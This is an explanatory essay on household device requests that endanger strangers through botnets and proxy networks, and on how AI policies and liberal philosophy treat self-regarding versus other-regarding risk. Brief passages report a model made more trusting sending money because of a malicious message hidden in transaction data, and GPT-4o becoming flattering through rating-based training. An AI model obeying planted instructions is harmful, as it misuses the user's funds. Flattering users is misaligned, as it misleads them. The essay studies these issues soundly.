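# Requests that seem to risk only the user: insecure devices, harm to others and AI assistant policy

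## Insecure home devices and the requests that create them

An insecure home device is an internet-connected household product, such as a laptop, router, camera or television box, that an outsider can take over without the owner's permission. Usually the owner has skipped software updates, kept the factory password, or bought a product whose maker deliberately compromised it. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with devices like these, and some of what they ask for makes the device less secure.

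Criminals take over insecure devices by the million and use them largely against strangers. A user can therefore ask in good faith for help with their own laptop, seemingly risking only their own files, and the damage may fall on people who had no say in it. Moral philosophers call an act self-regarding if it puts at risk only the interests of the person who does it, or of others who have freely consented, and other-regarding if it harms or puts at risk people who have not consented. It seems reasonable for an assistant to be more lenient about harm to oneself than about harm to others, but it is unclear whether that leniency should cover requests that leave a device insecure.

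### Five requests

The answer may depend a good deal on which device and which change. Suppose an assistant receives these requests, each from a different user:

1. Turn off automatic updates on an old laptop that stays online.
2. Make a home camera reachable from the internet, and leave the factory password in place.
3. Set up a cheap unofficial streaming box, the kind whose sellers promise hundreds of pay-TV channels for a single payment.
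4. Install an app that pays the user to share their internet connection.
5. Remove the antivirus program from a computer that is never connected to the internet or to any other machine.

All five users have ordinary motives. For example, updates interrupt work, and one user wants to check on the dog from the office. The offline computer is the control case. It exchanges no data with the internet, so its risk comes closest to affecting only the user. An assistant that treats it just like the camera is probably making a mistake.

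### How criminals recruit a household device

Malware is software that works against the owner of the device it runs on. A botnet is a group of devices that malware has put under one criminal's remote control, usually without the owners' knowledge. The controller can order all of them to send traffic to one website or network at once until it fails, which is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The controller can also rent the devices out as residential proxies. A residential proxy service routes its customers' traffic through home internet connections. The website receiving the traffic then records the household's IP address as the source, as the anoni.net community explains in *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026).

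Criminals run programs that scan the internet for devices with a known flaw or a publicly known factory password. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, grew this way, and its leaked code became the basis of many others. One of them, Satori, used about 100,000 hacked routers, video recorders and security cameras, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019). The camera request would expose another device to these scans. A home router normally blocks connections that nobody in the house has requested, and the user wants an exception for a camera whose password is public.

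Some streaming boxes arrive with malware already installed, so attackers don't need to break in. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google's investigators concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the back door and sold access to it. The malware got past Google's compatibility and security tests because it loaded when the owner first switched the box on. Google has since closed that gap.

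Careful buyers can end up with infected boxes too. Some of the infected models had Google's certification, and MECOOL, a brand with the same malware, became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023. The word "unofficial" in the request is therefore a decent but imperfect warning sign.

In other cases the owner installs the software, knowingly or not. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, lists products that carry proxy software, including phone and smart-TV apps, browser extensions, pirated video games and off-brand electronics like digital picture frames.

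Owners rarely notice any of this, mainly because the device keeps working and is unlikely to display a warning. The victim of an attack sees the devices' internet addresses but not their owners' names. Attacks also tend to be short. Cloudflare (2026), a US company that protects websites from attack, found that about nine in ten of the network-level DDoS attacks it blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes.

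Each device's share of the attack traffic can also be small. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025) describes an attack that Microsoft blocked in October 2025. It peaked at 15.72 terabits (trillion bits) per second and came from more than 500,000 internet addresses, most of them belonging to hacked routers and cameras. The average was at most about 31 megabits per second per address, roughly what streaming a couple of very high-definition films uses, so a household might mistake it for an ordinary slow connection.

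Even an owner who discovers XCPE on a box may be unable to remove it. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* reports that, as of 8 November 2026, Google had published no instructions for removing it from boxes already sold.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The botnet behind the attack on Microsoft was Aisuru, which emerged in late 2024. By mid-2025 its operators were breaking records for the size of DDoS attacks, and in October they used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Cloudflare (2026), in its yearly threat report, estimated that the two botnets together had between one and four million infected devices. The range is wide partly because it is hard to count infected devices when their owners don't know about the infection.

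Kimwolf infected devices behind home routers, where people tend to assume they are out of reach. Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, showed in January 2026 how criminals got to them. Many television boxes were already relaying strangers' traffic for a proxy company called IPIDEA. The criminals used those rented connections to reach the local networks of the boxes' owners and infect other Android devices there. Krebs on Security described the result as millions of infected boxes "virtually overnight". So a household that had only been relaying traffic could end up taking part in attacks, and one poor purchase could expose the other devices in the house.

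The largest attack peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare, which blocked it, dates it to November 2025 in its yearly report. PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) wrongly made it part of a campaign nicknamed "The Night Before Christmas", which began on 19 December 2025. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* places that campaign some weeks after the record attack and gives it a lower peak of 24 terabits per second. The quarterly report covers both events and attributes both to the combined botnet, which probably explains the confusion.

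According to Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026, 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and 100 gigabits per second can take most unprotected data centers offline. The November attack was more than 300 times as large as 100 gigabits per second. It was about fifty times the size of the 2016 Mirai attack, which measured 620 gigabits per second and kept the Krebs on Security site offline for almost four days.

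On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. American investigators seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to send commands, while Canadian and German police targeted the people they believed ran the botnets. Together, the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). (IoT, or "internet of things", refers to connected devices such as cameras and recorders.) Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru alone. The operators sold other criminals access to the devices, and some attackers demanded payment from their victims.

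The Justice Department says the devices are mostly products such as video recorders, web cameras and routers, whereas Cloudflare says the combined Aisuru and Kimwolf botnet consists primarily of Android televisions. These descriptions probably differ mainly because they cover different mixes of botnets. The difference matters little for the requests above, since the evidence includes both cameras and streaming boxes.

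It is less clear how much the March police action achieved. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the fall may reflect the March action. That is possible, but the surge in the quarter right after the action fits that explanation badly. New variants also keep appearing. Seizing a botnet's servers cuts criminals off from the devices but leaves most of the devices as insecure as before. After Synthient's disclosure in January, copycat botnets were already competing for the same vulnerable machines.

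### Renting out home connections

Renting out home connections draws less police attention than a record-breaking attack and can go on for years. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) reported that the Popa botnet made millions of television boxes relay strangers' traffic for about four years, and that its software seems to have had no other purpose. Security firms linked the botnet to NetNut, a proxy service whose parent company, Alarum Technologies, trades on the Nasdaq. Alarum disputed the description of NetNut as a botnet. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains.

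Some customers of proxy services only want to see a website as it looks from another country, or to collect public prices in bulk. Others use the household's internet address to hide who they are while they break into accounts or fake clicks on advertisements. During one week in June 2026, Google counted 316 groups of hackers, including criminals and spies, using connections it suspected were NetNut's, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). The device's owner also bears some of the risk, because traffic coming in through the device can reach other private devices on the same home network, according to Google.

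The Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, estimates that proxy services use twenty million US IP connections, according to *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026). The group believes that many of the people behind them don't know their connections are used this way. Google expects the XCPE takedown to cut the botnet's access not only to the 1.3 million boxes but also to at least ten million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines and equipment for remote medical care.

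The bandwidth-sharing app in the fourth request belongs to the same market, with the large difference that the user agrees to take part. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) explains that the app appeals to users because it offers a little money or a premium feature for the use of a connection that sits idle most of the day, which sounds harmless. The user may not have pictured a stranger's traffic going out to the internet under their household's address.

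The distinction between these apps and outright malware is less clear than it looks. In its report on XCPE, Google named several proxy providers whose software the infected boxes routinely downloaded. Among them was AppSalt, also known as Honeygain, which belongs to the Lithuanian company Oxylabs. Oxylabs did not answer Krebs on Security's request for comment. Being on that list does not make the app malware, and someone who installs it deliberately has not lost control of their device. But they can consent only for themselves. If a customer of the service uses their connection to break into someone else's bank account, the account holder has not agreed to any of it.

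### The laptop and the offline computer

Of the four requests that involve a connected device, the laptop request is the one where recent botnet cases give the least support for a risk to others. Those cases overwhelmingly involve gadgets, and an ordinary laptop behind a home router is not exposed to the whole internet as the camera would be. But a hijacked laptop can do everything a hijacked television box can, and a laptop without updates is vulnerable because it keeps flaws that criminals already know about, while its owner visits websites and opens attachments on it every day.

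How much risk the request adds depends on details the user may not mention. If the manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago, the laptop is already insecure, and turning off automatic updates adds almost no risk. If updates still arrive and the user plans to install them by hand every weekend, the added risk comes from a delay of a few days. If the user plans never to install them again, the risk grows with every flaw that criminals learn to exploit.

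Malware on the offline computer cannot receive commands or send traffic, so the machine cannot join a botnet or relay anyone's connection. The malware could spread only through physical media. Cloudflare's yearly report describes a worm, found in September 2025, that travelled on infected USB drives, and a drive used in the offline computer could in principle carry malware to a computer that is online. If no one moves a drive between them, and the offline computer holds no one else's records, the user is risking only their own files.

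## What AI policies say about risk to the user and risk to others

The five requests are hard to sort because the rules AI companies publish are not simply lenient about risks to the user and strict about risks to everyone else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a long set of instructions for its models called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". In the Model Spec, OpenAI is as firm about suicide as it is about bomb-making, and quite relaxed about some legal ways of hurting other people.

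### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top and hold no matter what anyone asks. Next are rules that OpenAI can change for a particular product, then instructions from developers (companies that build on OpenAI's models), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which a user can set aside without saying so. For example, a request for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic", which means to avoid limiting or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

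People outside the conversation have no level of authority, so the owner of a website that a botnet knocks offline can't instruct the assistant. Any protection for that owner has to come from a rule OpenAI wrote in advance or from the way the assistant interprets the user's request. OpenAI asks the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets instructions, but this helps more with a vague request than with a clear one such as "turn off automatic updates".

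OpenAI has since revised the document. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, 2026). It published a larger revision on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared that revision with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 text is therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's approach, apart from a few changes that matter for insecure devices.

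### Harm to the user

OpenAI wants to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. The assistant may push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. These rules alone would make the assistant very lenient with someone who wants to run a laptop without updates.

The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, however, is a root rule. A user who asks for painless ways to die should get sympathy and a crisis line, even if they appeal to autonomy. OpenAI extends the same care to ambiguous cases. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and replying with a list of shops counts as a violation. In another, a user who has gone two nights without sleep and feels close to "universal truths" asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland. The trip would mostly risk the user's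 own money, but the recommended reply is to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional, without providing flights.

These examples fit a concern about impaired judgment better than a general concern about people harming themselves. Someone in a crisis may ask for something they would not want a week later, but the user who is tired of update reminders is not in a crisis.

OpenAI is also careful when an inexperienced user could get hurt within minutes. In one example, a user on a video call points at a chainsaw and asks how it works. OpenAI recommends that the assistant assume the user is a beginner and suggest professional guidance. In a similar example about chopping vegetables, OpenAI considers it unhelpful to only refer the user to professionals, because the assistant should mention the user's loose grip on the knife. How cautious the assistant should be depends on how bad the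 injury could be and how much skill it takes to avoid it.

Financial risk gets lighter treatment. A user who asks whether to buy a particular stock should get information, a remark that index funds suit most people better, and a suggestion to see a professional. This rule has only developer-level authority, so a company building a finance app can change it.

### Harm to others

Many of the root rules deal with harm to other people. The one on dangerous information forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, "could harm people or property", or lead to large-scale harm. The wording does not exclude the user or the user's own property. OpenAI can't mean "could" literally, since that would forbid instructions for cutting down a tree, and it wants the assistant to help with knife technique. The word must mean something like a substantial chance of serious harm, but the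 rule sets no threshold. This matters for a camera with a public password, which could certainly harm someone's property.

Whether the assistant should comply depends heavily on the user's intent. It should refuse a user who wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy, but it should answer a user who just asks for the volume of such a bomb. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume good intent and comply. The users in the five requests all mean well, so the assistant has no reason to refuse any of them under rules about intent.

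The tobacco example is the hardest to reconcile with the view that OpenAI is stricter about harm to others. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI recommends that the assistant provide the plan right away, and counts opening with ethical questions as a violation. Cigarettes harm the people who buy them, who had some choice, and people who breathe in the smoke, who often had none. OpenAI therefore wants the assistant to give a safety warning to the chainsaw user, who may get injured, but no moral preamble to the founder, whose product will injure others. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chainsaw can injure someone within minutes, while a business plan harms nobody until a company exists. But it suggests that OpenAI cares more about how immediate the harm is and whether the activity is legal than about who gets hurt.

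OpenAI also forbids the assistant to adopt goals of its own, such as acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". The assistant should consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should not act on that aim directly unless someone instructs it to. It should refuse a request only when a rule or a higher-ranking instruction requires it. An assistant that refused the laptop request in order to protect strangers would need to point to a rule, but the rules on dangerous information, illicit behavior and imminent harm do not mention insecure home devices.

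### When the assistant acts on its own

The rule closest to the device problem concerns agents, assistants that carry out tasks themselves, such as changing settings or sending emails. OpenAI wants them to choose approaches that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users". The rule covers people outside the conversation even if the request is lawful and the user means well.

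The rule is mostly about how an agent does a job, though, and only rarely about whether to do it. That works well for the camera, because the agent can let the user check on the dog from the office without leaving a publicly known password on a camera that anyone can reach. But it works badly for the laptop, because the job is to turn off updates and there is no safer way to do that.

The rule on side effects also applies to an agent that opens the home network to the camera, but not to an assistant that explains in a chat how to do it, even though the camera ends up just as exposed.

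One of OpenAI's examples does involve weaker security. A user asks the assistant to follow the instructions on a company web page, and these include disabling two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and giving outsiders administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask whether the user really wants this, because an attacker may have tampered with the page. That concern would mostly disappear if the user had asked for the change directly, and the example doesn't indicate how the assistant should weigh the danger to other people.

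### The five requests under the 2025 rules

An assistant following the October 2025 text would probably help with the laptop, perhaps after mentioning the risks. It would also help with the offline computer. If it only gave instructions, it would have no clear rule for treating the camera differently, even though the camera is much more likely to harm a stranger.

An assistant that considers only the user's interests might still warn the camera's owner, because a stranger who knows the factory password can look into the living room. That warning would also help protect others. The assistant would have less reason to warn about the streaming box or the bandwidth-sharing app, since a hijacked box usually goes on playing films and the app pays its user.

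An assistant might refuse to help with the streaming box because of copyright rather than security. OpenAI has a root rule on respecting creators' rights, and one of its examples is a refusal to get around a news site's paywall. A box that promises hundreds of pay-TV channels for a single payment looks like a similar case. But copyright is a poor proxy for security, because some of the boxes in the XCPE botnet had Google's certification, and setting one up to watch paid subscriptions would raise no copyright concern.

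The case of the bandwidth-sharing app resembles that of the tobacco company because the user wants to earn money from a product that other people may use to do harm. Under the rules on intent, the assistant should help, since the user does not plan to break into anyone's bank account.

Under OpenAI's policy, the assistant must not ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It could still ask whether the computer ever goes online, which is a question of fact, or whether the user plans to install updates by hand. OpenAI discourages trivial questions, but asking whether the computer goes online would not be trivial, because the risk to others depends heavily on the answer.

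### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI built the newest version of its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

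Both ideas could cover the victim of a botnet, depending on what counts as foreseeable. Anyone who follows the news can predict that some cameras with factory passwords will end up in botnets, but it is much harder to predict whether this particular camera will. The new text covers the camera request if the general pattern is enough to make the harm foreseeable, but probably doesn't if there must be a likely victim.

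By contrast, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should instead consider what the user would do with more facts, more time to think, or a reminder of "overlooked consequences", and then let the user decide. Mowshowitz's summary is that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

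"Overlooked consequences" describes the problem with the device requests well, and a user who learns about those consequences may well change plans. But the reason for deferring to the user is weaker when the consequences fall on someone else. OpenAI's example is a person who might regret sending an angry email. The email also affects its recipient, so OpenAI already applies the approach to choices that affect others, at least when the damage is small.

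The revision also moves the rule on side effects from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. On paper, a user could tell an agent to ignore disruption to non-users, who would have no say. Mowshowitz regrets the change. He also reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That may be right, and other limits on harm remain at root level, but user level is still a strange place for a rule that partly protects people other than the user.

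Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. An owner who wants an insecure camera would make a better example, since respect for the user's choice conflicts with concern for those affected.

### Usage policies at other companies

Other developers publish usage policies, which are mainly rules for customers. These do not support a simple contrast between the user and others either. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in its December 2024 version, forbids content that facilitates self-harm in the same list as content that facilitates violent extremism. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models names self-harm and harm to others in a single item. Anthropic's usage policy, as of 2025, prohibits promoting self-harm as well as attacks on computer systems. (Anthropic's constitution for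 its Claude models is a separate document, which this comparison does not cover.)

The three companies' computer security rules are aimed mostly at attackers who write malware, break into networks or disrupt services. Meta's wording is the broadest because it also bans anything else that could interfere with a website or computer system. Taken literally, that might cover someone who leaves a camera open to a botnet. It would also cover a large share of ordinary computer owners, so Meta is unlikely to have meant it that way.

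A ban on self-harm in a usage policy covers suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, not bad investments or missed updates. The policies are mostly permissive about everyday risks, whether to the user or to others. Their strict rules are for severe harm to either, and the device requests fall well below that level.

### Serving the user and serving society

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment, which is useful for describing what the policies leave out. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes into account the system's effects on other people, including externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the choice that caused it and is not reflected in what the chooser pays.

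An assistant that turns off the laptop's updates exactly as the user asked succeeds completely at direct alignment, but it does worse at social alignment if criminals later use the laptop to attack a hospital's website. Making the assistant more capable or obedient would not help, because it carried out the request correctly. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment problems typically come from conflicts between what individuals want and what is good for the group, and that solving them takes governance, which includes both enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and creating new norms for AI systems.

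The device requests fit this account imperfectly. The user who wants to watch the dog has nothing against the owner of a distant website, and probably doesn't know that the camera could be used to attack the site. The assistant may therefore resolve some of the conflict by explaining the risk. But a user who understands what the bandwidth-sharing app does and still wants the money has a conflict of interest with the people the app's customers might defraud.

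Iason Gabriel and colleagues take a similar view in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind and outside researchers. They treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favors one party at another's expense, such as the user at society's expense.

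The word "disproportionately" means that the account requires comparing the user's benefit with the expected harm, which is harder than checking whether anyone else is affected. Some risk to strangers isn't enough to condemn help with the laptop, because almost any help puts others at some risk. Driving directions, for example, put one more car on the road, and nobody thinks an assistant should refuse to give them. OpenAI's chain of command has nothing quite like this comparison for ordinary lawful requests, although the new language about foreseeable consequences comes closer.

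### How models behave

Models do not always follow published rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), which examined how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged this. *SpecEval* reports that OpenAI partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of signal could plausibly favor users over strangers, because a stranger whose website goes down does not rate the conversation.

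In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) separate risk to the user from risk to others, though their purpose is to study how readily assistants rely on claims they cannot check. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, one that trusts the user and one that doesn't. In one conversation, a user wants to overwrite a shared code repository and mentions having already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives the plain overwrite command. The less trusting reply gives a version that stops if someone else has added new work, which protects the other volunteers with almost no inconvenience to the user.

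One group of scenarios involves stakes for a third party, such as a complaint to a landlord about a neighbor. Another involves risks that are supposed to fall only on the user, such as putting most of one's savings into a single investment or driving home through the night after a long shift. But a driver who falls asleep can kill other people, so the driving scenario belongs in the first group, or at least in both. The mistake is understandable, and it suggests that an assistant could easily treat an insecure laptop as a risk only to the user.

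Lasnier and colleagues then adjusted the internal activations of six models to make them more or less trusting. More trust made the models rely more on what users told them. It could also make them less safe. In one demonstration, a more trusting model sent money because of a malicious message hidden in a list of bank transactions, while a less trusting one ignored the message and finished the user's task. The experiment did not compare how lenient models are about the two kinds of risk, but it is relevant to the offline computer because the assistant has only the user's word that the machine never goes online. An assistant that always doubted this would fail users who are telling the truth, but if the user is wrong, others may be harmed.

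Training on a written spec can change a model's behavior considerably. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own training problems from a spec and then graded its own answers. The problems came in pairs that differed in one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether an agent had permission to act. Such pairs would suit the device requests well. For example, the same request to remove an antivirus program could appear once for an offline computer and once for a laptop that the whole family uses online.

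The researchers tested the trained model on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks. The original model scored 22.6, where lower is safer. Reinforcement learning lowered the score to 14.9 when the model graded its answers against both the spec and a checklist written for each problem. The score was 16.1 with the checklists alone and 26.7 with the spec alone, which is worse than the original model. These results come from one mid-sized model, Qwen 3.6-27B, so they may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a general line about caring for those affected would teach a model much about cameras and streaming boxes without worked cases.

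AgentHarm can't show how models handle the five requests. Its 176 harmful tasks have 176 benign counterparts that need the same tools, so each task is classed as harmful or harmless in advance. The camera request fits neither category, because the user's purpose is benign and the harm depends on what criminals do later. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their training made the model refuse too many safe requests. With reinforcement learning, the refusal rate on such requests rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%. A low rate is good for the owner of the offline computer, but an assistant could achieve it by helping with all five requests and never mentioning the risk to anyone else.

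## What makes an act self-regarding

An assistant that is more lenient about risks to the user than about risks to others has to decide which kind of risk each request involves. The best-known attempt to draw that line is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued for what philosophers call the harm principle, that society may use power over competent adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

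Mill gave two main reasons for leaving people alone in their own affairs. Adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and a public that meddles in private conduct usually meddles wrongly. Both reasons are weaker for insecure devices. A user who is tired of update reminders knows best how annoying they are, but probably knows less than the assistant about what a criminal could do with their laptop.

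Mill's principle limits compulsion but allows advice. He thought people could offer each other reasons and exhortations, even to someone who doesn't want to hear them, so a warning never conflicts with his principle, even when the computer is offline. It is less clear whether refusing to help does. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that control over one's own body includes a right to have an operation if a surgeon is willing to perform it (Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*). By the same reasoning, an assistant that declines to turn off updates doesn't take away the user's freedom, since the user can still change the setting by hand. But Mill wanted to protect people from social pressure as well as from the law, and a refusal by an assistant that many people rely on is closer to social pressure than one surgeon's refusal is.

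### Definite risk and contingent injury

Mill himself raised the objection that no one is "an entirely isolated being". People who ruin their health or waste their money also hurt those who depend on them, leave the community poorer and set a bad example. Mill admitted that such harm could be serious, but he did not think it always justified interference. He thought nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He also thought a spendthrift who can't repay a debt deserves blame for failing the creditor, and would deserve just as much if he had invested the money prudently.

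Mill thought a case leaves "the province of liberty" when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. He called injury "merely contingent" when the conduct behind it breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the one who acts. He argued that society can bear this kind of injury for the sake of freedom.

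The camera with a factory password fits parts of both descriptions. Criminals routinely scan for such cameras, so the risk is fairly definite even though nobody can name the victim in advance, and Mill's wording allows for a risk to the public at large. On the other hand, the owner has no obvious specific duty to the public, and a single camera's share of an attack may be too small for the victim to notice. (Many shares of that size can still add up to a serious harm, which philosophers call accumulative harm.)

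The camera probably belongs with the definite risks. The contingent injuries Mill discussed mostly involved people becoming less useful to society than they might have been, whereas a hijacked camera does actual harm. Mill also thought everyone owed a fair share of the work of defending others from injury. Changing a password could count as part of that share, but he wanted "some equitable principle" to fix its size, and it isn't clear what that principle would require of a camera's owner.

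### Which effects on others count

On the strictest reading of Mill, an act is self-regarding only if it has no effect on anyone else. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, an early critic of Mill, thought that separating such acts from the rest was like separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. Even the offline computer would fail this test, because a relative might be sad if its owner lost the family photographs. In *The Traditional Interpretation*, on the Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten rejects this reading because Mill openly granted that self-regarding conduct affects other people.

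Another reading relies on consent. In his opening chapter, Mill also protected conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, the political philosopher Ben Saunders thinks that consent explains the whole principle. On this view, Mill should have said that interfering with someone's liberty can be justified only to prevent harm to which the person harmed has not consented, whether that person is the one acting or somebody else.

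If everyone who uses a laptop agrees to do without updates, nobody in the household has a complaint. But the user cannot ask permission from the future victims of a botnet, because nobody can identify them yet. Consent also can't be necessary for every risk to others, because that would rule out driving to work. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the observation that people may impose some risks on others only with their consent and may impose other risks without it. The consent reading therefore needs a way to tell which risks require consent.

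J. C. Rees proposed in 1960 that an act is self-regarding if it doesn't affect other people's interests, even if it affects them in other ways. A devout Calvinist may suffer because a Catholic lives next door, but that suffering depends on the Calvinist's own sensitivities. Rees thought interests have a more objective basis in social recognition and prevailing standards about what people can legitimately expect from one another. A website owner clearly has an interest in keeping the site online, but it is less clear that those standards entitle the owner to expect strangers to update their laptops.

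The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that Rees's reading makes liberty depend on the standards of the majority, which Mill feared, and that it gives different answers in different societies. With insecure devices, the more likely problem is that prevailing standards are out of date and protect careless owners. Ted Honderich tried to avoid Wollheim's objection by counting the interests people ought to have, judged by what would produce the most happiness. But then someone would have to weigh the harms and benefits of skipping updates before deciding whether the act was self-regarding, so the label would add nothing to that assessment.

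The answer is clearest under Wollheim's own definition, which counts an act as self-regarding if it affects only the agent, or affects others solely because they believe it is right or wrong. An attack through the camera takes a website offline whatever the website's owner believes about passwords, so exposing the camera is not self-regarding on this definition. These readings differ mainly over offense, sympathy and bad example, and insecure devices hurt people in other ways.

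### Feinberg on harm and personal sovereignty

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) defines harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, as setting back another person's interests and also wronging them. Consent removes the wrong but may leave the setback, as when a boxer breaks an opponent's nose in a fair fight.

The owner of a website under attack certainly suffers a setback and a wrong at the attacker's hands. It is less certain that the camera's owner wrongs them too. In a passage that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt quotes in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), Feinberg does not count setbacks as harms if they result from justified or excused conduct. The camera's owner might have an excuse, such as not knowing about botnets.

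In *Harm to Self*, the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg argues for leaving people alone when they endanger only themselves. He compares a person to a sovereign nation whose territory includes the person's body, privacy, property and major life decisions. The person's authority within that territory is absolute, so even a small intrusion violates it, just as a single foreign fishing boat infringes a nation's sovereignty as truly as a squadron of fighter jets does. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his statement that a reckless person's life "belongs to him and to no one else".

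This authority extends only to decisions that "primarily and directly" affect the person who makes them. Feinberg accepted that some cases would be hard to classify, but said that twilight does not stop anyone from telling night from day. His clear case is a bachelor who works hard every day and drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening. The bachelor may sadden his colleagues and neglect his talents, but Feinberg did not think these indirect effects gave anyone else a say. He also specified that the bachelor "creates no substantial risk of harm" to other people. The owner of the offline computer is in much the same position, but the camera's owner does create such a risk.

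Feinberg also considered a narrower version of personal sovereignty, which would give absolute protection only to critical life decisions, such as whom to marry. He recommended it to liberals who want to allow seat belt laws without treating sovereignty as something to trade off against convenience. Update settings would fall outside this version even if they endangered only the user, so anyone who defends the laptop user by appealing to sovereignty needs the broader one.

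Philosophers distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when the choice is not really the person's own, for example because of ignorance or drunkenness. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism. An assistant that tries to protect strangers from the camera is not paternalistic in either sense. It would be paternalistic, however, if it pressed the user to keep the laptop updated for the user's own good but talked about botnets because that reason sounds more respectable. Mill disliked this sort of pretext. He said that if society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own sake.

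### The argument for leniency

The case for helping with all five requests can be put as a short argument:

1. The device belongs to the user.
2. The user accepts the risk.
3. Nobody else's interests are at definite risk.
4. Therefore, others have no claim to interfere.

Given Mill's principle, the conclusion follows from the premises. The question is whether the premises are true of each request.

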